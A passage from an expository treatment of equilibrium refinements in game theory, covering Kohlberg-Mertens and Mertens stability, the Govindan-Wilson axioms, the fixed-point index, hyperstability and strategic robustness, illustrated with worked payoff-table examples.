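| **Heads** | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| **Tails** | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |

Let q be the probability that player 2 shows heads. Player 1 earns 4q − 2 from heads and 2 − 4q from tails, and neither exceeds 1 as long as q is between 1/4 and 3/4. The equilibria are the profiles in which player 1 exits and q lies in this range.

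Suppose player 1 first decides whether to exit, and the players show coins only if player 1 stays. If player 1 stayed, they would be playing ordinary matching pennies, so backward induction requires q = 1/2.

Player 1 now gets a third option after staying, a lottery that leads to exit with probability 1/2 and to heads otherwise. Player 1 could already produce this mixture, so the new game is equivalent to the old one. The lottery earns 1.5 against heads and −0.5 against tails, or 2q − 0.5 on average. The game after player 1 stays is still zero-sum, and player 2 minimizes player 1's best payoff by making the lottery and tails equally good. That requires 2q − 0.5 = 2 − 4q, so q = 5/12. Player 1 would earn only 1/3 by staying and therefore exits at once, but backward induction now requires q = 5/12 instead of 1/2.

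If the lottery exits with probability α, the required value is

q = (4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α),

which falls from 1/2 toward 1/4 as α rises from 0 to 1. By symmetry, lotteries between exit and tails require values from 1/2 up to 3/4. All these games are equivalent, so invariance demands the same solution for all of them, and no single q will do. A closed set that contains the right equilibrium for every lottery must contain every q from 1/4 to 3/4.

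Hillas and Kohlberg conclude that the mistake is to insist on a single equilibrium. They interpret a player's mixed strategy as the other player's uncertainty about what that player will do. Player 1 only needs to believe that q is somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4 to know that exiting is best, and nothing in the payoffs makes that belief more precise. They say their understanding of this point is incomplete and see real problems with it when there are more than two players.

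### Three kinds of perturbation

Kohlberg and Mertens proposed three definitions of stability. In each, a solution is a minimal closed set of equilibria such that every small enough perturbation leaves an equilibrium near the set. The definitions differ in what they perturb. To compare them, we add to the game from the previous section a strategy X that always lowers player 2's payoff by ten units.

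| | L | R | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, −10 |
| **In** | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, −10 |

Player 1 always prefers Out, player 2 never uses X, and L weakly dominates R.

Hyperstable sets must withstand payoff changes, both in the game itself and in every equivalent game. As in the game without X, a tiny payoff change can make either (Out, L) or (Out, R) the only equilibrium, so a hyperstable set must contain both. If we also add a strategy that duplicates an even mixture of L and R and raise its payoff against Out, the even mixture becomes the only equilibrium. Since this works for every mixture of L and R, the hyperstable set consists of all of them.

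For fully stable sets, the perturbation shrinks each player's set of mixed strategies to a slightly smaller polyhedron in its interior, so every pure strategy has positive probability. The corner of player 2's polyhedron near L is the mixed strategy that results when player 2 aims for L, and the probability of a slip may depend on the intended strategy. Suppose player 1 slips to In with probability 0.001, and player 2 slips to X with probability 0.01 when aiming for L but only 0.0001 when aiming for R. Ignoring other, smaller slips, player 2 earns about 0.891 by aiming for L and about 0.998 by aiming for R. Player 2 therefore aims for R, and a fully stable set must contain (Out, R).

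KM-stable sets have to withstand a narrower kind of tremble. Each strategy s of player i becomes

(1 − δᵢ)s + δᵢτᵢ,

where δᵢ is small and τᵢ is a mixed strategy that uses every pure strategy. The same τᵢ applies whatever the player intends. Aiming for R then no longer protects player 2 from X, so only the other slips matter. If player 1 plays In with probability 0.001, L earns 1.001 and R earns 0.999. L is better for every choice of trembles, so {(Out, L)} is a KM-stable set.

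Kohlberg and Mertens rejected the first two definitions because both allow weakly dominated strategies such as R. The trembles in the third definition also amount to small payoff changes. For example, replacing Out with 99.9 percent Out and 0.1 percent In changes player 2's payoffs against it from 1 for both L and R to 1.001 for L and 0.999 for R. But no such tremble can favour R over L, while an error in the payoffs can.

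Whether an analyst should drop R therefore depends on the kind of error. If player 2's payoffs are certain and only player 1's behaviour is in doubt, player 2 has a reason to avoid R. If the payoff at (Out, R) could be off by 0.001, R might be the better choice in the true game. Hillas and Kohlberg, citing Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1988), similarly argue that if players are themselves as unsure about the game as about one another's choices, they have no reason to leave any Nash equilibrium, even one with dominated strategies.

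### The outside-option game

Govindan and Wilson discuss a game in which player 1 can take a safe payoff or enter a contest of coordination.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The profile (L,l) is a strict equilibrium. Out is also a best reply for player 1 if player 2 plays l with probability at most 2/3, because L then yields at most 2 and R never yields more than 1. The equilibria therefore form two components, one consisting of (L,l) alone and the other of Out with every probability of l from 0 to 2/3.

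Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium (1975) already used trembles, but requires only that an equilibrium survive *some* sequence of trembles that shrink to zero. (Out, r) meets this requirement. If player 1 slips to L and to R with probability 0.001 each, player 2's expected payoff from these slips is 0.001 for l and 0.003 for r, so player 2 plays r and player 1 stays out.

A KM-stable set must have an equilibrium near it under *every* small tremble. If player 1 slips to L with probability 0.004 and to R with probability 0.001, the slips give player 2 an expected payoff of 0.004 from l and 0.003 from r. Player 2 therefore plays l, and player 1 prefers the 3 from L to the 2 from Out. Player 2 could be indifferent only if player 1 played R more often than the tremble forces, which player 1 will not do because R gives at most 1. No equilibrium remains near the component with Out. The same happens,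 however small the trembles, whenever slips to L are more than three times as likely as slips to R, so an analyst who tried only equal slips would miss it.

(L,l) survives, since small slips cannot offset the losses from deviating from a strict equilibrium. It is the only KM-stable set of the game.

### The elimination test

Finding a harmful tremble can be hard, especially in larger games, and deleting strategies is often easier. By iterated dominance, a KM-stable set contains a KM-stable set of the game that remains after we delete a weakly dominated strategy. We can make three deletions in the outside-option game.

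| Deleted strategy | Reason |
|---|---|
| R | it pays at most 1, and Out pays 2 |
| r | with R gone, it ties with l against Out and is worse against L |
| Out | with r gone, L pays 3 |

Only (L,l) is left, so any KM-stable set in the component with Out would have to contain it. But (L,l) belongs to the other component, so the component with Out contains no KM-stable set.

The order of deletion can matter when a strategy is only weakly dominated. The test remains valid because, for each order, a KM-stable set must contain an equilibrium that survives it. In the game with rows T, M and B, one order leaves (T,L) and another leaves (T,R), and the KM-stable set consists of both.

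The deletions follow a line of reasoning called forward induction. If player 1 gives up a sure payoff of 2, she must be hoping for 3, so player 2 should expect L and reply with l. Kohlberg and Mertens applied the same idea to inferior replies, which are undominated strategies that are strictly worse than another strategy at every equilibrium in the candidate set. We add a column to the outside-option game to show the difference.

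| | l | r | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 5, 4 |

No strategy is dominated here. R yields 5 against z, and z is player 2's best reply to R. But player 2 never plays z in an equilibrium with Out, so R yields at most 1 at every such equilibrium. If we delete R, l weakly dominates r and strictly dominates z, and L is then better than Out. Since (L,l) is not in the set we were testing, the equilibria with Out again contain no KM-stable set. This deletion is not evidence against the stability of (R,z), a second strict equilibrium of the larger game, because R is not inferior at (R,z).

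An inferior reply can be deleted because, near the set, players use it only as often as the trembles force them to. The set must also withstand trembles in which this forced probability is tiny compared with all the others, and under such trembles the game behaves as if the strategy were missing. The reply must be strictly worse than a best reply at *every* equilibrium in the set, because if it ties at even one, a player might use it willingly nearby.

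The test examines one component at a time, repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies and strategies that are inferior at every equilibrium in the component until no more can be deleted. If the remaining game has no equilibrium in the component, the component fails the test and contains no KM-stable set. If only one component passes, it must contain a KM-stable set, because at least one component always does. The indices of the components sum to +1, so at least one is nonzero, and Pahl and Pimienta mention a result that every component with nonzero index contains a KM-stable set. If several components pass, the test does not show which of them contain KM-stable sets.

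### What KM-stable sets still lack

The game with the exit shows two weaknesses of the 1986 definition. Suppose player 1 means to exit but slips to heads more often than to tails. Player 2 wins when the coins differ, so player 2 shows tails more often until q reaches 1/4, where tails becomes as good for player 1 as exiting. Player 1 then shows tails just often enough to balance the slips to heads, which leaves player 2 indifferent. If slips to tails are more common, q is 3/4 in equilibrium by the same reasoning. If both slips are equally common, every q from 1/4 to 3/4 is possible.

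For every tremble, the perturbed game therefore has an equilibrium near one of the two end points. The KM-stable set contains only these two equilibria, so it is not connected, and it excludes q = 1/2, the value that backward induction requires when there is no lottery.

The omission does little harm here, because player 1 exits in any case. Hillas and Kohlberg report that Kohlberg and Mertens also gave an example by Faruk Gul in which a KM-stable set leads to a different outcome from the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, the basic form of backward induction. Kohlberg and Mertens knew of these defects and had presented their definition as a first attempt.

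*On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Hillas, 1990) proposes perturbing players' best replies instead of their strategies, so a solution must survive small errors in how players respond to one another. Hillas and Kohlberg consider this definition a rough approximation to Mertens's, and they note an error in Hillas's original proof about forward induction.

### Mertens's reformulation

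Mertens (1989) kept the trembles of 1986 but asked more of the equilibria that they leave behind. For the game with the exit, we can plot the equilibrium value of q against the balance between player 1's two slips:

```
  q
 3/4  ----------------+
                      |
                      |
 1/2                  |
                      |
                      |
 1/4                  +----------------
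        more slips    |    more slips
        to tails      |    to heads
                    equal
```

The 1986 definition requires only that some part of the plot lie above every tremble, and the two horizontal pieces alone do that. Mertens requires that part to be connected, so it must include the vertical piece. The stable set consists of the equilibria that this part approaches as the trembles shrink to zero. The plot keeps the same shape as they shrink, so his stable set contains every q from 1/4 to 3/4, the set that invariance and backward induction required.

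The connected part of the plot must also cover the trembles in a way that no continuous deformation can undo. One consequence is a fixed-point property. If the trembles depend continuously on the equilibrium that the players reach, then some equilibrium in that part is paired with the trembles it produces.

This is the property that ensures backward induction. If player 1 fails to exit, they should still play the coin game well, so suppose that slips to the better coin are more common. At q = 1/4 the better coin is tails, but q = 1/4 is an equilibrium only if slips to heads are at least as common as slips to tails, so the two conditions conflict. The same conflict arises at q = 3/4 with the coins reversed. At q = 1/2 the coins are equally good and the slips are equally common, so the conditions are compatible. Mertens's set contains a point where they are compatible, but the KM-stable set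 does not.

The strongest form of the covering condition requires that, for almost every small tremble, the chosen part of the plot contain the same nonzero number of equilibria, where each counts as plus or minus one according to its orientation. That number is one in the game with the exit. The count may use ordinary numbers or remainders after division by a prime. The sequel, *Stable Equilibria*, shows that most other ways of counting fail a "decomposition axiom", which requires that when two groups play separate games, the solutions of the combined game are the products of the two games' solutions. Govindan and Wilson use ordinary numbers because counting modulo 2 would reject a set with a count of 2 for no good reason.

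Mertens's definition meets all the 1986 requirements. He remarks that it gives the same solutions as the old definition except in "made up" examples. This remark is best understood as being about outcomes, because in the game with the exit, player 1 exits under both definitions, but the definitions select different sets of equilibria.

### Govindan and Wilson's axioms

Other definitions may share the attractive properties of a complicated one, so Govindan and Wilson start from three axioms and ask which solutions satisfy them. They take a solution to be a closed, connected set of equilibria.

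Their axiom B, on backward induction, requires that for every way of writing the game in stages, each solution contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium, a concept due to van Damme. In such an equilibrium, each decision is a best reply even if the other players make small mistakes, but players ignore the possibility of their own later mistakes.

Under Axiom D\*, adding irrelevant dominated strategies does not change the solutions. A new strategy is irrelevant only if it gives the other players the same incentives as some mixture of old ones. In the game with rows T, M and B, suppose player 1 initially has only T, so player 2 is indifferent between L and R. Adding M gives player 2 a reason to choose R, so M is relevant even though player 1 would never play it. M would be irrelevant if it gave player 2 the same payoff in both columns. Restricting the axiom to irrelevant strategies avoids the conflict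 with admissibility.

Under Axiom I\*, the solutions stay the same when we place the game inside a larger one without changing the original players' decisions. The larger game may contain duplicate strategies and outsiders, whose payoffs may depend on what the original players do.

Duplicates are enough to show how the axioms work in the outside-option game. Add a strategy Mix that plays Out with probability 3/4 and L with probability 1/4. Let player 1 first choose between Out and continuing. If player 1 continues, the players move simultaneously in this table:

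| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Mix** | 2.25, 1.75 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Mix gives player 1 a higher payoff than R in both columns, so player 1 never plays R. Player 2 then prefers l, and player 1's best reply is L. Continuing therefore gives player 1 a payoff of 3, and backward induction leaves only (L,l). Without Mix, the players could expect (R,r) if player 1 continued, which would make Out sensible. Since the two games are equivalent, axioms B and I\* together rule out any solution in which player 1 always plays Out. Hillas and Kohlberg used the same argument with a similar game, which led them to suspect that backward induction and invariance together imply something close to the full strength of stability.

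Govindan and Wilson prove a result of this kind for any finite number of players. It covers generic extensive-form games, which are played in stages and have payoffs that avoid exceptional coincidences. Mertens's stability satisfies all three axioms. If another solution concept also satisfies them, each of its solutions to such a game must contain a stable set in Mertens's sense. All equilibria in a solution lead to the same outcome in these games, so every outcome that the concept selects is stable.

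The proof uses Mertens's fixed-point property to construct a game. If a solution contains no stable set, there is a continuous rule for choosing trembles that no equilibrium in the solution matches. Govindan and Wilson add outsiders to the original game, some of whom apply this rule while others try to imitate the result. They also add dominated strategies that let the outsiders influence what players believe after an unexpected move. If a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game agreed with the solution, it would provide a match, which is impossible, so the solution violates axiom B.

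Govindan and Wilson conclude that each solution contains a stable set, though the solution may be larger. For generic two-player games, their earlier work proves the stronger result that every solution is itself a stable set, but it also assumes admissibility. Coincidental payoffs, such as ties between outcomes, remain an open problem. They describe a game by Mertens with such ties in which backward induction gives both players 0, while the only stable set leads to a range of outcomes.

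Stronger versions of D\* and I\* lead instead to components with nonzero index. Govindan and Wilson prefer stability because these versions don't account for what players would believe after an unexpected move, and because they conflict with admissibility.

### Checking a set that passes

Govindan and Wilson call verifying stability directly "a forbidding task". It requires plotting the equilibria for every small tremble, then checking the plot's topological and algebraic properties. They suggest three approximations. One can eliminate candidates with dominance, invariance and forward induction, as above, consider only connected sets of admissible equilibria, or try trembles suited to the game, such as frequent slips to L in the outside-option game.

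An example by van Damme, which Hillas and Kohlberg discuss, shows what remains to be done when elimination gives no answer.

| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

(U,l) is a strict equilibrium. There are also equilibria in which player 1 stays out and player 2 plays c with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Both U and D are best replies at some of these equilibria, and no pure strategy is dominated, so there is no strategy to delete.

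An even mixture of l and r gives player 2 a payoff of 1.5 against U or D, while c gives 2, so an admissible strategy cannot use both l and r. The equilibria with Out therefore split into two separate pieces, one where player 2 mixes l and c and one where player 2 mixes c and r.

In the test of the first piece, player 2 is indifferent between l and c when U is twice as likely as D. If player 1's slips make U more than twice as likely, player 1 must add some D, which is worthwhile when player 2 plays c with probability 2/3. If the slips make U less than twice as likely, player 1 must add some U, which is worthwhile when player 2 plays l with probability 2/3. For every tremble, one of these two equilibria survives, apart from tiny adjustments for player 2's own slips, so the first piece contains a KM-stable set. A similar argument works for the other piece. Hillas and Kohlberg state that both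 pieces are also stable in Mertens's sense.

Van Damme considers this result too permissive. After player 1 enters, (U,l) is the only equilibrium of the remaining game that pays player 1 more than 2, so he argues that player 2 should take entry as a sign that player 1 chose U. Hillas and Kohlberg disagree. When player 2 plays l with probability 1/3 and c with probability 2/3, player 1 is indifferent between Out and D and prefers both to U. If player 1 then enters unexpectedly, player 2 has no compelling reason to think that player 1 chose U.

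## Using the index to test stability under all payoff changes

Hyperstability is the Kohlberg-Mertens concept closest to strategic robustness, because both require an equilibrium or a set of equilibria to survive every small payoff change, not just trembles. But a hyperstable set must also survive such changes in infinitely many equivalent games, so nobody can check it directly. The index replaces this check with an integer that depends only on the original game.

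### Crossing the diagonal

A fixed point of a continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself is a number x with f(x) = x, where the graph of f meets the diagonal. Its index is +1 if the graph crosses from above the diagonal to below it as x increases, and −1 if it crosses from below to above. If the graph touches the diagonal without crossing it, the index is 0.

A single crossing survives any small change to f, because the graph still lies above the diagonal on one side and below it on the other, so it must cross in between. A small change can, however, remove two crossings with opposite signs together. Suppose f(x) − x = (x − 0.49)(x − 0.51) for x near 1/2. The graph crosses at 0.49 with index +1 and at 0.51 with index −1, and between these points it dips at most 0.0001 below the diagonal. Raising the graph by 0.0002 near 1/2 removes both fixed points.

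Nash equilibria are also fixed points, because each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In the coordination game, let q be the probability that player 2 plays L. Player 1's best reply switches from B to T as q rises past 1/4, and player 2's reply to it switches from R to L, which gives a new value of q:

```
new q
  1  |   +-----------*   index +1
     |   |         /
     |   |       /
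     |   |     /
     |   |   /
     |   | /
 1/4 |   *               index −1
     | / |
  0  *---+               index +1 (at q = 0)
     0  1/4          1   q
```

The graph jumps up through the diagonal at the mixed equilibrium, where q = 1/4, so this equilibrium has index −1. If we extend the flat pieces a little beyond 0 and 1, the graph crosses the diagonal from above to below at both ends, so (T,L) and (B,R) each have index +1.

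### Rules for larger games

With more players or strategies, the direction of the crossing becomes the sign of a determinant, taken from the derivatives of x − f(x). For a component that contains many equilibria, the index is a signed count of the equilibria that appear near it after a typical small payoff change. Four rules often make it unnecessary to compute anything:

- A strict equilibrium has index +1. It is the only best reply to every profile near it, so the graph is flat there.
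- The indices of a game's components sum to +1.
- After a small enough payoff change, the indices of the equilibria near a component sum to that component's original index.
- Adding or removing duplicate strategies does not change the index. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, notes that the same holds for strategies that are strictly worse than a best reply at the equilibrium in question.

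For typical two-player games, the second rule follows from the Lemke-Howson algorithm, which finds an equilibrium by following a path from an artificial starting point. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) explains that such paths join the equilibria and the starting point into pairs with opposite signs. The starting point counts as −1, so its partner is an equilibrium with index +1, and the other equilibria cancel in pairs.

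The third and fourth rules together show that a component with nonzero index withstands small payoff changes in every equivalent game. The sum can be nonzero only if at least one equilibrium contributes to it, and adding duplicate strategies does not change it.

Here are the values for several games from earlier sections.

| Game | Component | Index |
|---|---|---|
| coordination game | (T,L) | +1 |
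| | (B,R) | +1 |
| | mixed equilibrium | −1 |
| outside-option game | (L,l) | +1 |
| | player 1 stays out | 0 |
| van Damme's game | (U,l) | +1 |
| | player 1 stays out | 0 |
| matching pennies | mixed equilibrium | +1 |

The indices of a game's equilibrium components sum to +1. In the outside-option game and van Damme's game, the strict equilibrium has index +1, so the only other component has index 0. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so that equilibrium has index +1.

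All three equilibria of the coordination game are hyperstable, including the mixed one, which is not strategically robust. The index does not measure how much error an equilibrium can tolerate. (T,L) and (B,R) both have index +1, although their tolerances are 3/2 and 1/2.

The sign of the index does not affect hyperstability, but it matters for other questions. Kontogiannis and colleagues cite a theorem that an isolated equilibrium has index +1 exactly when one can make it the game's only equilibrium by adding strategies that are inferior replies at it. An equilibrium that can be made unique this way must have index +1, because the added strategies leave its index unchanged and a game's only equilibrium has index +1. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game has index −1, so it can never be made unique this way.

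Van Damme's game shows that payoff changes can do much more than trembles. The equilibria in which player 1 stays out contain KM-stable sets, but raising player 2's payoff at (Out, l) from 2 to 2.001 removes all of these equilibria. Player 2 now prefers l to c when player 1 stays out. Player 1 could offset this only by sometimes playing D, but playing D at all makes r better than c for player 2, and once player 2 stops playing c, player 1 prefers U. Trembles toward U don't have the same effect as the payoff change, because they raise player 2's payoff from c as well as from l.

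### Computing the index

When the rules don't settle the matter, a two-player game with regular equilibria has a simple formula, due to Lloyd Shapley (1974). At such an equilibrium both players use the same number of strategies, k. Add a constant to each player's payoffs to make them all positive, and let A and B be the k × k tables of player 1's and player 2's payoffs from the strategies in use. Then

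index = (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ × the sign of det A · det B.

At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, adding 1 to every payoff gives both players a table with rows (4, 1) and (1, 2). Both determinants are 7 and k is 2, so the index is −1. At a pure equilibrium, k is 1 and both determinants are positive, so the index is +1.

Pahl and Pimienta mention that in 2009 Anne Balthasar extended Shapley's formula to two-player games with equilibria that are not regular. The formula makes it easy to find the sign of a given equilibrium, but finding an equilibrium with a particular sign is harder. Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that the search for one with index +1 is complete for PPADS, a class of problems that includes finding an equilibrium of a two-player game, whatever its index.

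With three or more players, one can use the determinant that tests for regular equilibria, but it gives no answer when it is zero. Pahl considers a game by Eilon Solan and O. N. Solan in which three players choose between a and b. The profile (a,a,a) is a strict equilibrium, and there is another equilibrium in which everyone mixes evenly. Let z, x and y be the amounts by which players 1, 2 and 3 raise their probability of a above 1/2. The players' gains from choosing a instead of b are then

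- player 1: 4(x − y + xy)
- player 2: 4(y − z + yz)
- player 3: 4(z − x + zx).

At the mixed equilibrium all three are zero, and so is the determinant. But we can solve the last two equations for x and y, which gives x = z/(1 − z) and y = z/(1 + z). Player 1's gain then becomes 12z²/(1 − z²), which is zero at z = 0 and positive on both sides, like a graph that touches the diagonal without crossing it, so the index is 0. If we add 0.01 to player 1's payoffs from a, the gain is positive for every z near 0 and the equilibrium disappears. If we subtract 0.01, the equilibrium splits into two, at z = 0.029 and z = −0.029, whose indices have opposite signs.

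Pahl develops an algebraic method for cases like this, where every player uses every strategy and the equations reduce to a single variable. In these cases, the index of an isolated equilibrium is +1, −1 or 0, and it is 0 exactly when some small payoff change removes the equilibrium. This class includes every isolated, completely mixed equilibrium of a three-player game in which each player has two strategies. Outside this class, an isolated mixed equilibrium of a three-player game can have any integer as its index.

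Listing every complete plan of action in a game played in stages can produce a huge payoff table. Pahl (2023), in *Polytope-form games and index/degree theories for extensive-form games*, develops an index that one can compute from the game tree itself.

### Removing a component with index 0

Pahl and Pimienta use the outside-option game to explain whether some small payoff change always removes a component with index 0. Player 1 is willing to stay out as long as player 2 plays r with probability at least 1/3. They first consider the contest on its own, where (L,l) gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, (R,r) gives them 1 and 3, and the other two profiles give both players 0.

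The contest has three equilibria. At (L,l) player 2 never plays r, so player 1 would want to enter. The other two keep player 1 out. They are (R,r), with index +1, and a mixture in which L and r each have probability 3/4, with index −1. Since their indices sum to zero, one can alter the contest so that no equilibrium keeps player 1 out.

In this game, lowering player 1's payoff v at (R,r) is enough to eliminate both (R,r) and the mixed equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, player 2 plays r with probability 3/(3 + v). As v falls from 1 to 0, this probability rises from 3/4 to 1, and player 2's strategy becomes the same as at (R,r). Once v is negative, L is better than R against both columns, so neither equilibrium exists. With v = −1, for example, (L,l) is the only equilibrium.

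A change in payoff from 1 to −1 is large, so the second step applies it only with a small probability ε. With probability 1 − ε, the players play the original outside-option game, and with probability ε, they go straight to the altered contest. Player 1 knows which game they are playing, but player 2 doesn't. If ε is zero, player 1's plan for the altered contest never affects the payoffs, so it only creates duplicate strategies and the whole game is equivalent to the original. Raising ε from zero to 0.001 changes no entry in the payoff table by more than 0.003.

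The last step is to check that no equilibrium remains near the component. If player 1 stays out of the original game, player 2's choice matters only in the altered contest. Player 1 plays L there, so player 2 plays l, and player 1 would then rather enter the original game and get 3. There is also no equilibrium in which player 1 enters only occasionally, because L is the only sensible way to enter, and that gives player 2 another reason to play l.

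This game doesn't need such an elaborate construction, since raising player 2's payoff at (Out, l) from 2 to 2.001 also removes the component. But Pahl and Pimienta show that the same steps work for every component with index 0 in a generic two-player game played in stages, even if the unreached part is not a separate contest and altering it requires duplicate strategies.

### Why equivalent games are needed

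Govindan and Wilson conjectured in 1997 that a component withstands small payoff changes exactly when its index is nonzero. They considered only changes to the original game. Esther Hauk and Sjaak Hurkens refuted this in 2002 with a game in which a component has index 0 and still withstands all such changes. By the third rule, every typical small change to such a game must leave at least two equilibria near the component whose signs cancel.

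The following game was built for illustration and has the same property. Player 1 can stay out or enter in one of six ways.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **E1** | 1, −1 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **E2** | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **E3** | −1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **E4** | −5, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **E5** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **E6** | 1, 0 | −5, −1 | 1, 0 |

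Out is a best reply as long as player 2 plays each column with probability between 1/6 and 1/2. These equilibria form one component.

Suppose player 2 gets a bonus of 0.002 for a and 0.003 for b when player 1 stays out. Player 1 can cancel the bonuses by playing E1 with probability about 0.002 and E2 with probability about 0.003, since E1 lowers player 2's payoff from a by one unit and E2 lowers the payoff from b by one unit. Player 2 is then indifferent among a, b and c, and can play them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which makes player 1 indifferent among Out, E1 and E2. So there is an equilibrium close to the component.

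The same is true of any other small bonuses. Player 1 uses E1 and E2 if c has the smallest bonus, E2 and E3 if a does, and E3 and E4 if b does. Neighbouring cases share a strategy or overlap, so small changes elsewhere in the table leave no gap between them.

But with the bonuses of 0.002 and 0.003 there is a second equilibrium nearby. E6 gives player 2 the same payoffs as E2, so player 1 can use E1 and E6 instead, while player 2 plays a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Player 2's determinant in Shapley's formula is the same at both equilibria. After we add 6 to each payoff, player 1's determinant is 72 at the first equilibrium and −72 at the second. The indices are therefore +1 and −1, and the component has index 0. Changes to this table can move the two equilibria but cannot make them meet and cancel.

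### What is proved and what is open

Adding duplicate strategies allows payoff changes that the original table does not. Hauk and Hurkens therefore suggested revising the conjecture to say that the hyperstable components are exactly those with nonzero index. In 2005 Govindan and Wilson proved a version of this for all finite games, but they had to strengthen the definition of hyperstability.

A component is hyperstable if, in every equivalent game, all small enough payoff changes leave an equilibrium near it. How small the changes must be may depend on the game, but for a *uniformly* hyperstable component a single bound must work in all equivalent games. Govindan and Wilson proved that a component is uniformly hyperstable exactly when its index is nonzero. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2023) states that if the index is 0, then for any size of change, some equivalent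 game has a change of that size that leaves no equilibrium near the component.

The safe size might still be positive in every equivalent game but shrink towards zero as the number of duplicates grows. A component like that would be hyperstable with index 0. Pahl and Pimienta's theorem rules this out for generic two-player games played in stages, so in those games a component is hyperstable exactly when its index is nonzero. Govindan and Wilson report that a second paper by Pahl and Pimienta, *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games: The N-Player Case*, extends the theorem to any number of players, and they list it as a 2026 manuscript in preparation.

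Nobody has proved or refuted the equivalence for arbitrary finite games, and Govindan and Wilson conjecture that it fails for some. A component with a nonzero index is hyperstable in any finite game, but an index of 0 rules out hyperstability only if the game is generic or the analyst finds a change that removes the component. Pahl leaves open the related question of whether a completely mixed equilibrium can have index 0 and still withstand every small change in the original game, but believes that such an example exists.

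The index also explains why a hyperstable set can't be just part of a component. Govindan and colleagues prove that one can choose any finite number of points in or near a component and assign each an index of +1 or −1, as long as these sum to the component's index. A small change to some equivalent game then makes those points the only equilibria near the component, with the assigned indices. If the component's index is nonzero, all the points can lie close to any chosen equilibrium in it, so a set that leaves out part of the component isn't hyperstable.

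They illustrate this with a game by Kohlberg and Mertens whose equilibria form a closed loop. Along part of the loop, player 2 plays L and player 1 is indifferent between t and b. We can add a copy of L and give both players tiny bonuses so that player 1 wants to match t with L and b with the copy, while player 2 wants to avoid the match. A further tiny bonus for t makes all other strategies unattractive. The players are then playing matching pennies for tiny stakes, and in the only equilibrium player 1 plays t and b with equal probability. If player 2's bonuses reward a match instead, the result is a small coordination game with three equilibria, and the even mixture has index −1. Hyperstability of the component therefore guarantees some equilibrium near the loop, but payoff errors too small to measure determine where on the loop it lies.

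## Where strategic robustness and Kohlberg-Mertens stability agree and differ

In a finite game, every strategically robust equilibrium is also KM-stable as a single-element set, but many KM-stable equilibria are not strategically robust. This is mainly because KM stability allows for small mistakes in how players carry out their strategies, while strategic robustness allows for any small error in the payoffs.

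### Why a strict equilibrium is KM-stable

The strategically robust equilibria of a finite game are its strict equilibria, so let x\* be strict. If a player switches from their strategy in x\* to another pure strategy while the others stick to x\*, the player's payoff falls by at least g. The same switch may raise the player's payoff if the others play differently, so let G be the largest increase any such switch can produce.

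Now suppose the players tremble. From the point of view of one player, there is some probability P that none of the others slips. In that case the switch costs at least g, and otherwise it gains at most G. The player's own slips occur whatever the player intends, so they don't affect the comparison. The switch therefore lowers the player's payoff as long as

P·g > (1 − P)·G.

When trembles are small, P is close to 1, so the inequality holds and x\* is still an equilibrium of the game with trembles. Actual play differs from x\* only by the trembles. The set {x\*} is therefore KM-stable, since a set with one member cannot be made smaller.

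In the coordination game, a player who switches away from (T,L) loses 3 if the other player doesn't slip and gains at most 1 if the other player does, so (T,L) remains an equilibrium as long as each player slips with probability below 3/4. For (B,R), the loss is 1 and the possible gain is 3, so it is sure to remain an equilibrium only if that probability is below 1/4.

A second proof uses the fact that trembles amount to small payoff changes. *On strategic stability in discontinuous games* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2011) replaces each payoff with its expected value after slips. Adding the slips to an equilibrium of the resulting game gives an equilibrium of the game with trembles. Any essential equilibrium of a finite game is therefore KM-stable on its own, even if it is not strict. But this proof gives a weaker bound on the slips. In the coordination game, (B,R) has a tolerance of 1/2, and slips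 with probability δ can change a payoff by up to 3(1 − (1 − δ)²), so the proof covers only δ up to about 0.087.

A strict equilibrium also passes the test for fully stable sets, in which each player has to choose from a slightly smaller polyhedron of mixed strategies. Suppose each player can still put probability 1 − ε on their strategy in x\*. If the others stay close enough to x\*, every other pure strategy gives the player a payoff at least g/2 lower than that strategy does. Let H be the largest possible difference. Compared with playing the strategy in x\* for certain, playing it with probability 1 − ε lowers the player's payoff by at most εH, while putting probability w on other strategies lowers it by at least wg/2. A best reply therefore puts at most 2εH/g on other strategies. For small ε, best replies to profiles near x\* are themselves near x\*, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem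 gives an equilibrium of the restricted game near x\*.

To prove hyperstability, we have to consider payoff changes in every equivalent game. Such a game may contain exact copies of the strategies in x\* and strategies that duplicate mixtures. When the other players play x\*, a strategy that duplicates a mixture with weight w on strategies outside x\* lowers a player's payoff by at least wg. Let g′ be the smallest such loss from any strategy that is not an exact copy, and suppose every payoff changes by less than g′/2. By Nash's theorem, the altered game restricted to the copies has an equilibrium. Every other strategy still does worse against it, so it is also an equilibrium of the whole altered game. It uses only copies of x\*, so {x\*} is hyperstable.

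### Stable equilibria that are not robust

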